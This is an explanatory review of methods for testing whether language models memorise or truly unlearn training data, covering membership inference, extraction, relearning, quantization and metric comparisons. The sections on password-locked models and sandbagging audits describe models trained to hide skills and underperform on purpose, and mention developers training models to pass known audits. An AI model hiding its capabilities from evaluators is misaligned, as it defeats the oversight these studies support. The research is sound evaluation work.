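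The most thorough recent test, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), is less discouraging. It ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. It matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality, and a classifier without access to the models told them apart no better than chance. The best attacks, including the simple zlib ratio, had an average AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.66 for Min-K% and 0.65 for loss. Min-K%++, which *DUSK* (2025) uses in its version of the privacy-leakage score, had only 0.56.

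The averages hide large differences between types of text. This table gives the mean AUC of the attacks that scored at least 0.60 overall.

| Training text | AUC |
|---|---|
| School maths problems with worked solutions, used in the last stage of training | 0.90 |
| School maths problems, used in the middle stage | 0.88 |
| Java code | 0.64 |
| General web pages | 0.62 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 |
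| Chat responses ranked by preference | 0.50 |

Membership inference is therefore quite useful for checking whether a developer trained a model on a maths benchmark, but no use for checking a particular academic paper. Repetition does not explain the difference, because the web pages appeared about nine times each in the training data and the worked maths solutions only 1.25 times each.

Even these results may slightly overstate how well the attacks work. Shi and colleagues removed non-members that shared many 13-word sequences with the training data, and Duan and colleagues' experiment suggests that removing them makes the attacks look better. The classifier would not detect this advantage, because it uses only the words in each text and not whether they also appear in the training data.

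Poor matching can lower the results as well as inflate them. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching members to non-members, the AUC on web pages about maths rose by 0.29 for the loss attack but fell by 0.31 for the zlib ratio. An attack may therefore also fail because the comparison was badly chosen.

### Testing many texts at once

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that the attacks do work on large models if the tester combines the scores of many documents. The statistics support this in principle. If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, averaging $n$ independent texts turns an AUC of $A$ into

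$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(A)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.55 for one paragraph becomes 0.90 for 100 paragraphs. In practice, paragraphs from one book are not independent, so the gain would be smaller. A publisher with thousands of articles might still get a useful answer where the author of one article could not. However, averaging also magnifies any difference in date or topic, so a poorly matched comparison could make a false accusation look almost certain.

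### What do extraction and membership inference each miss?

Extraction misses memorised text that the model is too unlikely to output, such as much of *The Da Vinci Code*. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data. Of these, 713 were in it, compared with about 500 expected by chance. They estimated that, with the first 50 tokens of each text as the prompt, even the easiest to extract would have taken over 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

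Membership inference shares ROUGE's difficulty with rewording and can miss a text after a tiny change. Duan and colleagues set a threshold at which the loss attack wrongly flagged 10 per cent of unseen texts, then replaced one random token in texts that the model had trained on. The attack flagged essentially none of the altered texts. When they instead replaced 5 per cent of the tokens with words of similar meaning, it flagged only about 2 per cent of the texts. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also notes that a paraphrase can keep sensitive information without matching any training text.

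Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that neither kind of test can replace the other. They define memorisation as the average change in a score $h$, between 0 and 1, when a text $x$ is in the training data instead of another random text:

$$\text{mem}_h(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(M_{\text{with }x},\, x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h(M_{\text{without }x},\, x)\big]$$

Some scores use only the probabilities a model gives to the text itself, such as loss. These scores can show clear memorisation even when every extraction method almost always fails. Extraction can also recover a text in full from a model whose scores show no memorisation.

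The proofs use models built for the purpose, so they show what is possible but not what usually happens. Che and colleagues also fine-tuned public models with about 1.5 billion parameters and planted several kinds of leak. None of the standard tests they tried caught every leak. In one experiment, they ran unlearning until the model passed a check for verbatim copying of a secret. A different prompt still recovered the secret every time in three of four cases, and 81 per cent of the time in the fourth. This matters most when a developer has a reason to cheat, because one who knows which test an auditor will use can train a model to pass it.

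Extraction is also poor evidence when a secret is easy to guess. Guessing without the trained model recovered 32.1 per cent of the more predictable strings that Che and colleagues planted, and none of 39 less predictable ones. A membership test worked almost perfectly on both kinds.

### Is verbatim recall overrated as a privacy risk?

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that privacy researchers spend too much time on both kinds of test. They classified 1,322 papers from leading conferences and found that 48.4 per cent were about models leaking their training data. Less than 8 per cent covered the risks Mireshghallah and Li consider more pressing, such as AI agents passing on private files or models working out someone's location from a photograph. They describe verbatim recall of main training data as overrated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times, citing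 the weak results of extraction and membership attacks.

Mireshghallah and Li's argument is fairly convincing for an ordinary person whose details appear once or twice in trillions of words. It is much weaker for text that appears often, such as the Harry Potter novel that Cooper and colleagues extracted almost in full. Mireshghallah and Li also accept that fine-tuning carries a real risk, because the datasets are smaller, are repeated more and often include user data. Companies that fine-tune a model on medical notes or customer emails face this risk.

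Weak attacks also offer only uncertain reassurance. Hayes and colleagues did better than chance by using far more computing power, and a method that needs less might one day match them. Even if the average risk of a leak is small, the law can still require a test. Che and colleagues point out that erasure requests under the EU's data protection law rest on the assumption that someone can verify the removal. A company that receives such a request has to show that it has dealt with that person's data.

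## If fine-tuning brings content back, was it there all along?

An auditor checking whether a company has removed someone's data from a model can go beyond asking questions or measuring probabilities by training the model further to see whether the data comes back. Researchers call this relearning. For example, an unlearned model might name the wrong city when asked where an author was born, then correctly answer "Warsaw" after a few minutes of fine-tuning.

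That result is hard to interpret. Fine-tuning may have undone whatever was stopping the model from answering, in which case the fact was in the weights all along. But if the new training text mentioned Warsaw, the model may have learned the fact from it. Early relearning tests often did not settle which had happened. Hu, Fu and colleagues point out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) that Lynch and colleagues had retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter novels, which contain direct answers to some of the questions they then asked it.

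### Training on some facts and testing on others

The cleanest solution is to keep the tested answers out of the fine-tuning text. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made a Llama 3 model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They chose facts that don't help with one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century. If accuracy on the held-out facts rises, the fine-tuning can't have taught them. The method works only if unlearning suppressed all the facts in a similar way, so that undoing the suppression for some undoes it for the rest.

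They also give an exact definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the model's weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, the weights would not have been predictably different if the true answer had been 1949. Nobody can compute this directly, so accuracy on the held-out facts serves as an estimate.

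Besides the dates, they used questions from WMDP and from MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. Whenever unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 per cent, fine-tuning brought accuracy on the held-out facts back to at least 88 per cent of the original model's.

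The original model went through the same fine-tuning before the comparison, so practice with the question format doesn't explain the result. But 88 per cent of the accuracy is not 88 per cent of the knowledge. On a test with four options, a model that knows nothing gets 25 per cent. If the original model scored 60 per cent, a model with no knowledge left would already have a "recovery rate" of 42 per cent. It is better to subtract what a model that never learned the facts would score:

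$$\text{share surviving} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{never}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never}}}$$

Here each $A$ is a model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. If the original score is 60 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent becomes a surviving share of 79 per cent, which is still most of the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also tried unlearning invented birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. They concluded that testing unlearning on fine-tuned information may make it look more robust than it is for information from a model's main training. Models also learn about TOFU's fictional writers by fine-tuning, so results on TOFU may understate how much survives when a developer tries to remove something a commercial model learned from the web.

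### How fast does it come back?

Another control is to compare speeds. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own forgetting by relearning lists of nonsense syllables and seeing how much time he saved compared with learning them the first time. The equivalent for a language model uses the retain model, which never saw the forget set. If $n$ is the number of training steps a model needs to reach a given accuracy on the forget set, then

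$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{unlearned}}}{n_{\text{retain}}}$$

If the retain model needs 100 steps and the unlearned model needs 20, the savings are 80 per cent. The unlearned model presumably still held much of what it was relearning. The training text in this test can contain the answers, because it helps both models equally.

Deeb and Roger object that relearning speed usually has no reliable baseline. Commercial models, for example, have no retain model to compare against, so nobody can say whether relearning in 20 steps is fast. They also note that some methods deliberately make a model slow to fine-tune. Such a model could show no savings while still containing the information. Unlearning that damages a model could have the same effect by accident.

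### Training on unrelated text

Training an unlearned model on text unrelated to the forgotten facts sometimes brings them back, even though the model can't learn them from that text. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned Llama models on a dataset unrelated to their 100 historical facts, and separately on the retain set, which has closely related questions in the same format. The table gives worst-case accuracy, which counts a fact as remembered if the model answers any version of the question correctly. The original model scored 76 per cent. JensUn is their own method, which trains the model to answer "No idea".

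| Method (200 steps of unlearning) | After unlearning | Then trained on unrelated data | Then trained on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL-Div | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 23% |

GradDiff had mostly hidden the facts, and two thirds of what the original model could state came back without anyone supplying it again. Yet anyone choosing by the scores after unlearning would have preferred GradDiff to RMU.

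Some of the 51 per cent may be luck. Before fine-tuning, the GradDiff model often repeated a single token, so it could hardly guess right. Fine-tuning on ordinary text presumably made it answer normally again, which gave it about 30 chances to guess each fact. Running the same steps on a model that never learned the facts would show how much guessing adds to the score. Guessing probably doesn't explain most of the 49-point rise on questions about names, dates and places.

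The JensUn model had failed every version of every question, which is about as strict as a test of answers gets, yet after fine-tuning it answered 23 of the 100 (last column). When Singh and colleagues ran JensUn for 400 steps instead of 200, that figure fell to 3 per cent, while GradDiff's stayed at 53 per cent.

In a harder test of JensUn, they fine-tuned the model on the forgotten questions and answers for two of the five historical topics. Accuracy on the other three topics was 5 per cent after 200 steps and 15 per cent after 1,000. The paper's title describes the forgetting as "almost irreversible", which seems fair for 200 steps and a bit generous for 1,000.

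RMU's good result on unrelated data seems to conflict with *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, which reports that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after RMU. The form of the test may explain the difference, because WMDP's questions are multiple-choice, while Singh and colleagues' require a written answer. Hu and colleagues found that an RMU model easily relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, but they could not get it to complete sentences well.

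### Why would irrelevant text help?

Hu and colleagues studied the mechanism with lists of first names. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on lists in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then made it unlearn them until it never produced the pair. Next they trained it on the same lists cut off after "Anthony". The model began to write "Mark" after "Anthony" again, although the pair did not appear in the new training data.

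Their explanation is that unlearning lowers the probability of each word but leaves the link between the words in place. Once training makes "Anthony" likely again, "Mark" comes with it. Pairs with stronger links came back more easily. When the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the model produced it in 100 per cent of tests after 17 steps. It did so in 23 per cent of tests when the pair had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once.

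They also varied the new training text:

| Text used for relearning | Tests in which the pair came back |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No relearning | 0% |

Even fine-tuning on gibberish brought back some of the content. This is a useful control because it measures how much of the recovery comes from almost any change to the weights.

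Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern on TOFU. One invented author had written two books, "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, the model gave the second title as "Tensor Law". Training it on questions that mentioned only the first book brought back "Le Petit Sultan", a title it was unlikely to guess.

Their results on WMDP are harder to assess. They trained unlearned models on publicly available general articles related to the hazardous questions, after checking that the articles didn't contain the answers. A judge model rated the original model's answers 5.9 on average on a ten-point scale. Unlearning with NPO lowered this to 1.0, and relearning raised it to 5.1. But the judge was rating the quality of the answers, and the unlearned models wrote near-nonsense, so a model that knew no virology could also gain several points just by writing fluent paragraphs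 again.

### Sentence form or subject?

Relearning seems to depend less on text about the forgotten subject than researchers first assumed. The BLUR benchmark, from some of the same researchers as *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, reported that such text works best. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that BLUR had trained some models for more steps than others, because it made one pass over each text and the texts differed in length. With equal numbers of steps, and counting the best result at any step, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back about as much as character descriptions did.

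They suggest that the form of the sentences matters more. To test this, they made a Llama 2 model unlearn ten TOFU authors, then asked it for each author's full name given a birthplace and date of birth. They compared two sets of relearning text. The first had other questions about the same ten authors, and the second had questions about different authors that asked for full names with the same wording.

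After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, fine-tuning on questions about the same authors brought back none of the names, while fine-tuning on questions about different authors brought them back within a few steps. This is surprising because the questions about the same authors contain the names the model was supposed to produce, as in "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?" It also makes the experiment convincing, because the model couldn't have learned the names from the questions that restored them.

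Yoon and colleagues measured how much unlearning suppressed each part of an answer. They found that it suppressed the name less than the template ("The full name of the author is"), which is made of the filler words that also distort ROUGE. Training on other sentences with the same template restored the template, and the name came back with it. An unlearning method can therefore get a very low ROUGE score mainly by making the model unable to begin its usual sentence.

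To fix this, they reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the damage isn't concentrated in a single template. After 50 steps of this, the names did not come back. Singh and colleagues also trained on paraphrases, which may partly explain why JensUn holds up, although GradDiff used the same paraphrases and did not hold up.

### Rounding the weights

A model can also recover information without any training. Developers often quantize a model, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A four-bit weight can take only 16 values, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest one.

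Rounding can undo unlearning when unlearning has moved the weights only slightly. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning moved a weight from 0.62 to 0.60. Both round to 0.6, so rounding erases the change. In general, if unlearning moves a weight by a distance $d$ and the allowed values are $\Delta$ apart, the chance that the rounded value changes is about $d/\Delta$ (for $d$ smaller than $\Delta$). If the typical move is a twentieth of the gap, about 95 per cent of the weights round to the same values as they would have before unlearning.

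Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported this effect in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Rounding the weights to four bits raised that to 83 per cent. These methods are especially vulnerable to the effect because they try to change the weights as little as possible.

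This is among the best evidence available on the recover-or-teach problem, because rounding adds no data and so can't teach the model anything. It can also happen without an attacker, since someone who rounds the model only to run it on a laptop may restore the information by accident.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Zhang and colleagues' remedy uses a larger learning rate, which moves the weights far enough for the change to survive rounding, but a weight can move a long way without the information leaving the model. Singh and colleagues report that the facts JensUn targeted stayed hidden at both eight and four bits, but the relearning results are better evidence of what remains in the model.

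### Models that never read the material

These tests would be easier to interpret if researchers knew how a model behaves when it never learned the information. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues built such models for *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text that could help someone make a biological weapon out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

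They then tried to add the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They estimate that this was more than ten times the resistance existing methods achieved on finished models. The fine-tuning text was full of the missing material, so the models were being taught the subject, and they learned it slowly. An unlearned model that regains its old scores after a few hundred examples is therefore very unlikely to be learning the subject from nothing.

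Filtering has its own limits as evidence of what a model can or can't do. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine might do much better than it would alone. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help a company that receives a deletion request afterwards.

### Eighty-one books

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, used fine-tuning to find out how much copyrighted text commercial models hold. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, all since superseded. GPT-4o summarized what happens in each passage of a book, and the model being tested had to expand the summary into a passage in the author's style. The prompt contained no deliberate quotation from the book, although the summaries occasionally repeated a phrase from it.

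Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed the summaries in its own words. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on passages and summaries from Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. In a separate experiment, they trained and tested on books by the same author, bringing the number of test books to 81.

The main score is the share of a book's words that fall in a run of at least five words that also appears in any of the model's answers. It is calculated from 100 answers for each passage and excludes runs that already appear in the summary.

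| | Share of the book covered |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning, 81 books | 7.4% |
| Three models trained and tested on the same author, 30 books | 35.2% |
| Three models trained on Murakami, 51 books by others | 48.5% |

GPT-4o's longest match before fine-tuning was 26 words. Afterwards, the models produced unbroken matches of more than 460 words. A match that long can't be chance, and fine-tuning on Murakami's novels can't have taught a model the text of *The Hunger Games*. For passages like these, the weights held the text before fine-tuning, and the low score reflected the model's tendency not to reproduce it.

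The averages need careful interpretation. In the Murakami experiment, 76.6 per cent of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words, 11.7 per cent were in runs of 10 to 19, and 11.7 per cent were in runs of 20 or more. So of the 48.5 per cent, roughly 37 points come from the shortest runs and fewer than 6 from the longest. Novels are full of short phrases like "closed the door behind her", and a model with 100 attempts at the same scene will produce many of them.

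Liu and colleagues checked for this with two controls. Comparing a book with an unrelated book gave a coverage of 0.9 per cent. Comparing a book with what the fine-tuned models had written about an unrelated book gave 11.1 per cent. GPT-4o's 7.4 per cent before fine-tuning is below the second figure, so it is not evidence of memorisation. However, GPT-4o's own chance level may have been lower then, because it wrote in a different style.

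Even 11.1 per cent is probably too low a floor, because a passage about an unrelated book has different characters and events, while the real test gives the model the right names and plot. Results for individual books suggest how large the difference could be. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered 47 per cent of John Grisham's *The Client*, close to the overall average, but no answer contained a match of more than 20 words. It covered 92 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and matching runs of more than 50 words made up 69 per cent of the book. *The Client* has about half the coverage of *Coraline*, but the evidence that the model copied it is thin, while the evidence for *Coraline* is overwhelming. All the test books came out before the models' training ended. Running the same procedure on a novel published after training ended would show how much coverage a model can get from a summary alone.

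Two further experiments address whether the fine-tuning merely taught the models a task. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, led the models to reproduce as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as training on Murakami did. Training on synthetic stories, with summaries in the same format, raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long matches. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works by reactivating text from the main training data, which surely included Woolf and not the synthetic stories. That may be right, but they tested only one book, and the synthetic stories also differ from Woolf in being machine-written. Training on a recent, human-written novel that the models had never seen would separate the two explanations.

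The best support for their reading comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released it both before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. The earlier version's output covered up to 92 per cent of a book, with one match of 2,680 words. The chatbot's output covered 10.5 to 24.5 per cent of the books tested, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised that to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. The earlier version gives direct evidence of what the chatbot's weights once held.

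The study also shows how exact matching can mislead. To check whether the models could have picked up the books from scattered quotations online, Liu and colleagues searched for long matches in two large collections of web text. With exact matching, about 90 per cent of the matches longer than 150 words were missing from both collections, but only about 13 per cent were missing when they ignored capitalisation and punctuation. In one case the web copy differed from the book by little more than its style of quotation mark. The smaller figure still suggests that some of the text came from complete copies of the books, but quoting the larger one would badly overstate the case.

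The result also matters for the output claim, because OpenAI and Google sold fine-tuning as a service and the researchers used it without access to the weights. A developer who says its model will not print a book needs to say whether that includes versions customers have fine-tuned. Filters can help. Gemini often returned an empty answer with a notice that listed recitation as the reason and named the book. These results don't contradict the finding in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which concerned Llama and the evidence before that court.

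### Skills behind a password

When a model can do a task only after fine-tuning, it may have already had the skill or it may have learned it from the fine-tuning. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studies models that are known to have a hidden skill. The researchers trained them to do their best when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Without the password, the models seem unable to write decent code, but the researchers know that they can and how well they do it.

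They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password, using examples of good answers. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single example was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability, and 512 examples did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. One solved problem is too little to teach a model to program, so the skill must have been there already.

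Training on examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, also worked in part. The locked model ended up better than Llama 7B, though still short of its own best. A model that outperforms the one it copies must have got the extra ability from somewhere else, so this comparison can help separate recovery from teaching when no better control is available. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including skills that the researchers had locked with a different password.

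When Greenblatt and colleagues had only poor examples but could tell good answers from bad, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts. This recovered most of the ability, provided the poor examples were good enough to start from. If a model never makes a good attempt, however, the tester has nothing to reward. The researchers warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable for skills that exceed what humans can demonstrate, and safety evaluators will increasingly care about those skills.

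A password lock may be unusually easy to break. For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues built a tougher one that scrambled the model's internal states when the password was missing. Clever prompts could still unlock multiple-choice answers, but only fine-tuning unlocked programming. An evaluator who relied on prompts alone would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't program.

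In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute had one team train some models to underperform on purpose and another team try to identify them. Training on one correct example was enough to restore the full performance of every model that was holding back, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. A rise after fine-tuning therefore shows that the earlier score was too low, but not that the model had been hiding anything.

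### How much training is a fair test?

A developer can always object that the tester gave the model enough training to learn anything. Whether this is a good objection depends mainly on the training text.

If the text can't teach the answers, there is little reason to limit the training. Deeb and Roger make this point in favour of their method, which allows hundreds of training examples where other relearning tests are limited to a few. The main risk is stopping too early or too late. JensUn's figure rose from 5 to 15 per cent when the training ran five times as long, while on TOFU Hu and colleagues found that recovery fell again after about 40 steps. Yoon and colleagues deal with both problems by checking every step and reporting the highest result. Picking the highest of many results also makes a high score by chance more likely, so a control model should go through the same procedure.

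If the fine-tuning text contains the answers, the result depends heavily on the amount of training. With enough training, the unlearned, original and retain models all learn the answers and reach the same score. With too little, the unlearned model has not yet recovered anything. The informative range is in between, where the unlearned model may score well above the retain model, which never saw the material. Reporting the whole curve for both models is much better than picking one number of steps, which someone could choose to favor either conclusion.

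For a capability claim, the test should instead use as much fine-tuning as a realistic attacker could do, because people who want a dangerous skill don't care whether fine-tuning recovered it or taught it. If anyone can download the model's weights, that might be the 300 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance*, or more, but it might be none if customers can reach the model only through a chat window. A developer who later publishes the weights or starts selling fine-tuning would have to repeat the test.

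The choice of fine-tuning text can matter even more than the amount. With *The Handmaid's Tale*, a tester who had fine-tuned only on the synthetic stories would have found almost no long matches, and might have told a court that the model didn't hold the book. Training on Woolf showed that it did. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, someone who used the obvious text, about the right authors, would have recovered nothing from a model put through 50 steps of unlearning, however long they trained it. So when relearning fails, the tester should be able to show that the same recipe works on a model known to contain similar hidden material, such as a password-locked model.

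## Which measures are right about models whose training is known?

A score meant to detect knowledge should differ between models that have the knowledge and models that don't. Researchers can test this by training some models with a set of facts and others without it, then checking whether the score distinguishes the two groups.

*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, an earlier comparison, had no such models. It computed several scores for a range of unlearned models, before and after attacks such as relearning, and measured how closely the two sets of results correlated. Under relearning, extraction strength had the highest correlation and ROUGE the lowest. But a high correlation shows only that a score is consistent, and the score can still be wrong both before and after the attack. According to the paper, a low correlation might also be due to the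 unlearning methods rather than the score.

### Thirty models with the facts and thirty without

Dorna and colleagues made 60 versions of Llama 3.2 1B. All of them learned about nine tenths of TOFU's invented authors. They differed in what they learned about the remaining tenth, the forget set:

| 30 models that had the facts | 30 models that lacked them |
|---|---|
| The original questions and answers | Nothing further |
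| Questions with reworded answers | The original questions with wrong answers |
| Biographies of the authors | Biographies of real celebrities |

There are ten models for each of the six training sets, one for each combination of five learning rates and two stopping points. The differences between the training sets make the test harder for scores that are sensitive to wording. A model trained on wrong answers has learned the style of TOFU's answers without the correct facts, and a model trained on biographies has learned the facts without being trained on them as answers to questions.

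Dorna and colleagues call a score's AUC on these models its faithfulness. ROUGE's was 0.79, which means it would rank a randomly chosen pair, with one model from each group, incorrectly about one time in five. Each model's score is an average over the whole forget set, so a metric can have a high AUC and still misgrade many individual answers.

The most faithful of the 12 scores was the truth ratio, at 0.95. TOFU introduced the truth ratio to compare an unlearned model with the retain model. Dorna and colleagues changed it so that a higher value means more knowledge:

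$$\text{truth ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{true}}}{p_{\text{true}} + p_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the model's probability for a reworded correct answer, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is its probability for a wrong answer of similar structure. If these are 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio is $0.3/(0.3+0.1) = 0.75$. A model with no preference gets 0.5. The two answers share most of their filler words, so learning only the template does little to raise the ratio.

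### Does the verdict survive rounding and relearning?

None of the 60 models had gone through unlearning, so the faithfulness results do not cover the most important case, a model that has the facts but has learned not to state them. ROUGE could score much lower than 0.79 at detecting such models.

The robustness test checks the scores on unlearned models indirectly. Dorna and colleagues took about 400 unlearned models and, for each score, kept those that still worked reasonably well and whose score indicated forgetting. They then either quantized the models to four bits or trained them for one pass on the forget set. If the facts were gone, quantizing should not raise the score, and retraining should not raise it faster than it does for the retain model.

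Let $m$ be the score before the change and $m'$ the score after it, with higher values meaning more knowledge. Let $\Delta = m' - m$ be the rise after relearning, for the unlearned model or the retain model. The formulas for robustness to quantization ($Q$) and relearning ($R$) are

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\, 1\right), \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{ret}}}{\Delta_{\text{unl}}},\, 1\right)$$

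Lee and colleagues object that these formulas penalise only increases. Quantization can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score whether or not it still has the facts, and the formula for $Q$ treats that drop as perfect stability. Their replacements penalise changes in both directions:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unl}} - \Delta_{\text{ret}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}| + |\Delta_{\text{ret}}|}$$

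Some invented cases show the difference:

| Change in the score | Original formula | Symmetric formula |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding raises it from 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Rounding lowers it from 0.60 to 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Relearning adds 0.20, against 0.08 for the retain model | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Relearning adds 0.02, against 0.08 for the retain model | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Both studies take the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$, which is low if either is low. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of that result and faithfulness.

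### The results

Lee and colleagues repeated the test with the same model and benchmark, using 150 unlearned models for the robustness part. They added several measures based on a model's internal states, including their own Unlearning Depth Score, which uses activation patching. In each cell, the first figure is from Dorna and colleagues and the second is from Lee and colleagues. A dash means Dorna and colleagues did not include the measure.

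| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | – / 0.971 | – / 0.968 | – / 0.900 | – / 0.951 |
| Logit lens | – / 0.927 | – / 0.959 | – / 0.812 | – / 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 / 0.891 | 0.95 / 0.970 | 0.68 / 0.770 | 0.85 / 0.875 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 / 0.817 | 0.92 / 0.984 | 0.59 / 0.605 | 0.80 / 0.782 |
| Min-K% (membership inference) | 0.93 / 0.907 | 0.48 / 0.923 | 0.57 / 0.532 | 0.67 / 0.774 |
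| Truth ratio | 0.95 / 0.947 | 0.92 / 0.996 | 0.43 / 0.234 | 0.73 / 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 / 0.722 | 0.93 / 0.934 | 0.48 / 0.203 | 0.70 / 0.456 |
| ROUGE against a reworded answer | 0.89 / 0.832 | 0.93 / 0.951 | 0.45 / 0.064 | 0.72 / 0.209 |
| CKA (similarity of internal states) | – / 0.648 | – / 0.997 | – / 0.013 | – / 0.051 |

ROUGE's overall score fell from 0.70 to 0.456. Nearly all the fall came from relearning, where ROUGE rose far more in unlearned models than in the retain model, and its quantization figure barely changed. The unlearned models were recovering facts they still held, while the retain model had to learn them for the first time. This is not the reason Lee and colleagues gave for changing the formulas.

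The two studies disagree about how stable membership inference scores are under quantization. In the first, the four scores rated 0.81 to 0.93 for faithfulness but only 0.48 to 0.61 for stability under quantization. In the second, they rated 0.88 to 0.94 for stability. The new formula is more lenient about increases, but this explains only part of the gap. If Min-K% had changed by the same amounts as in the first study, the symmetric formula would have given it at most about 0.65, not 0.923. The choice of models probably accounts for the rest. Dorna and colleagues quantized only models unlearned at the lowest learning rate, where rounding is most likely to undo the unlearning, while Lee and colleagues mention no such restriction. The instability may therefore mostly affect models that unlearning has changed only slightly.

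The overall column is a poor guide by itself. A score that gives every model the same number would have a faithfulness of 0.5, which is chance for an AUC, and a robustness of 1 under the symmetric formulas, because it never changes. The harmonic mean of the two is 0.67, well above ROUGE's 0.456 and the truth ratio's 0.542, even though ROUGE is clearly more informative than a constant. Faithfulness and robustness should be read separately, and a faithfulness of 0.5 should count as zero.

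### Why do other token-matching scores beat ROUGE?

Extraction strength and exact memorisation also count matching tokens, and they give no more credit for synonyms than ROUGE does. But they were more faithful than ROUGE in both studies, so word matching alone can't explain ROUGE's lower faithfulness.

One likely reason is that they supply some of the true text. Suppose two models are tested on the earlier reference, "The author was born in Warsaw in 1867". Model A has learned the template but not the facts, and answers "The author was born in Lisbon in 1902". Model B has learned the facts, but from a biography, and answers "Warsaw, 1867". Once Model B is given the reference's first word, though, it predicts all the others correctly.

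| Score | Anna (lacks the facts) | Ben (has the facts) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Extraction strength | 0 | 0.88 |

ROUGE ranks the two models in the wrong order. Exact memorisation ranks them correctly because Ben no longer has to choose the reference's wording unaided, but it still gives Anna credit for six filler words. Extraction strength gives Anna no credit because she gets the last word wrong.

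The ROUGE variant in the table supports part of this explanation. It still counts matching words, but it gives less credit for TOFU's usual template because it compares the model's answer with a reworded reference. Using it raised faithfulness by about 0.1 in both studies.

Extraction strength also did much better than ROUGE under relearning, perhaps because the two scores select different models for the test. A model that has only learned to begin with "I don't know" gets a low ROUGE score, so it is counted as having forgotten, and it then recovers quickly. Extraction strength is more likely to detect that the model can finish the answer from a short opening, and so to exclude it. If this explanation is right, a low extraction strength is better evidence than a low ROUGE score that a model lacks the knowledge.

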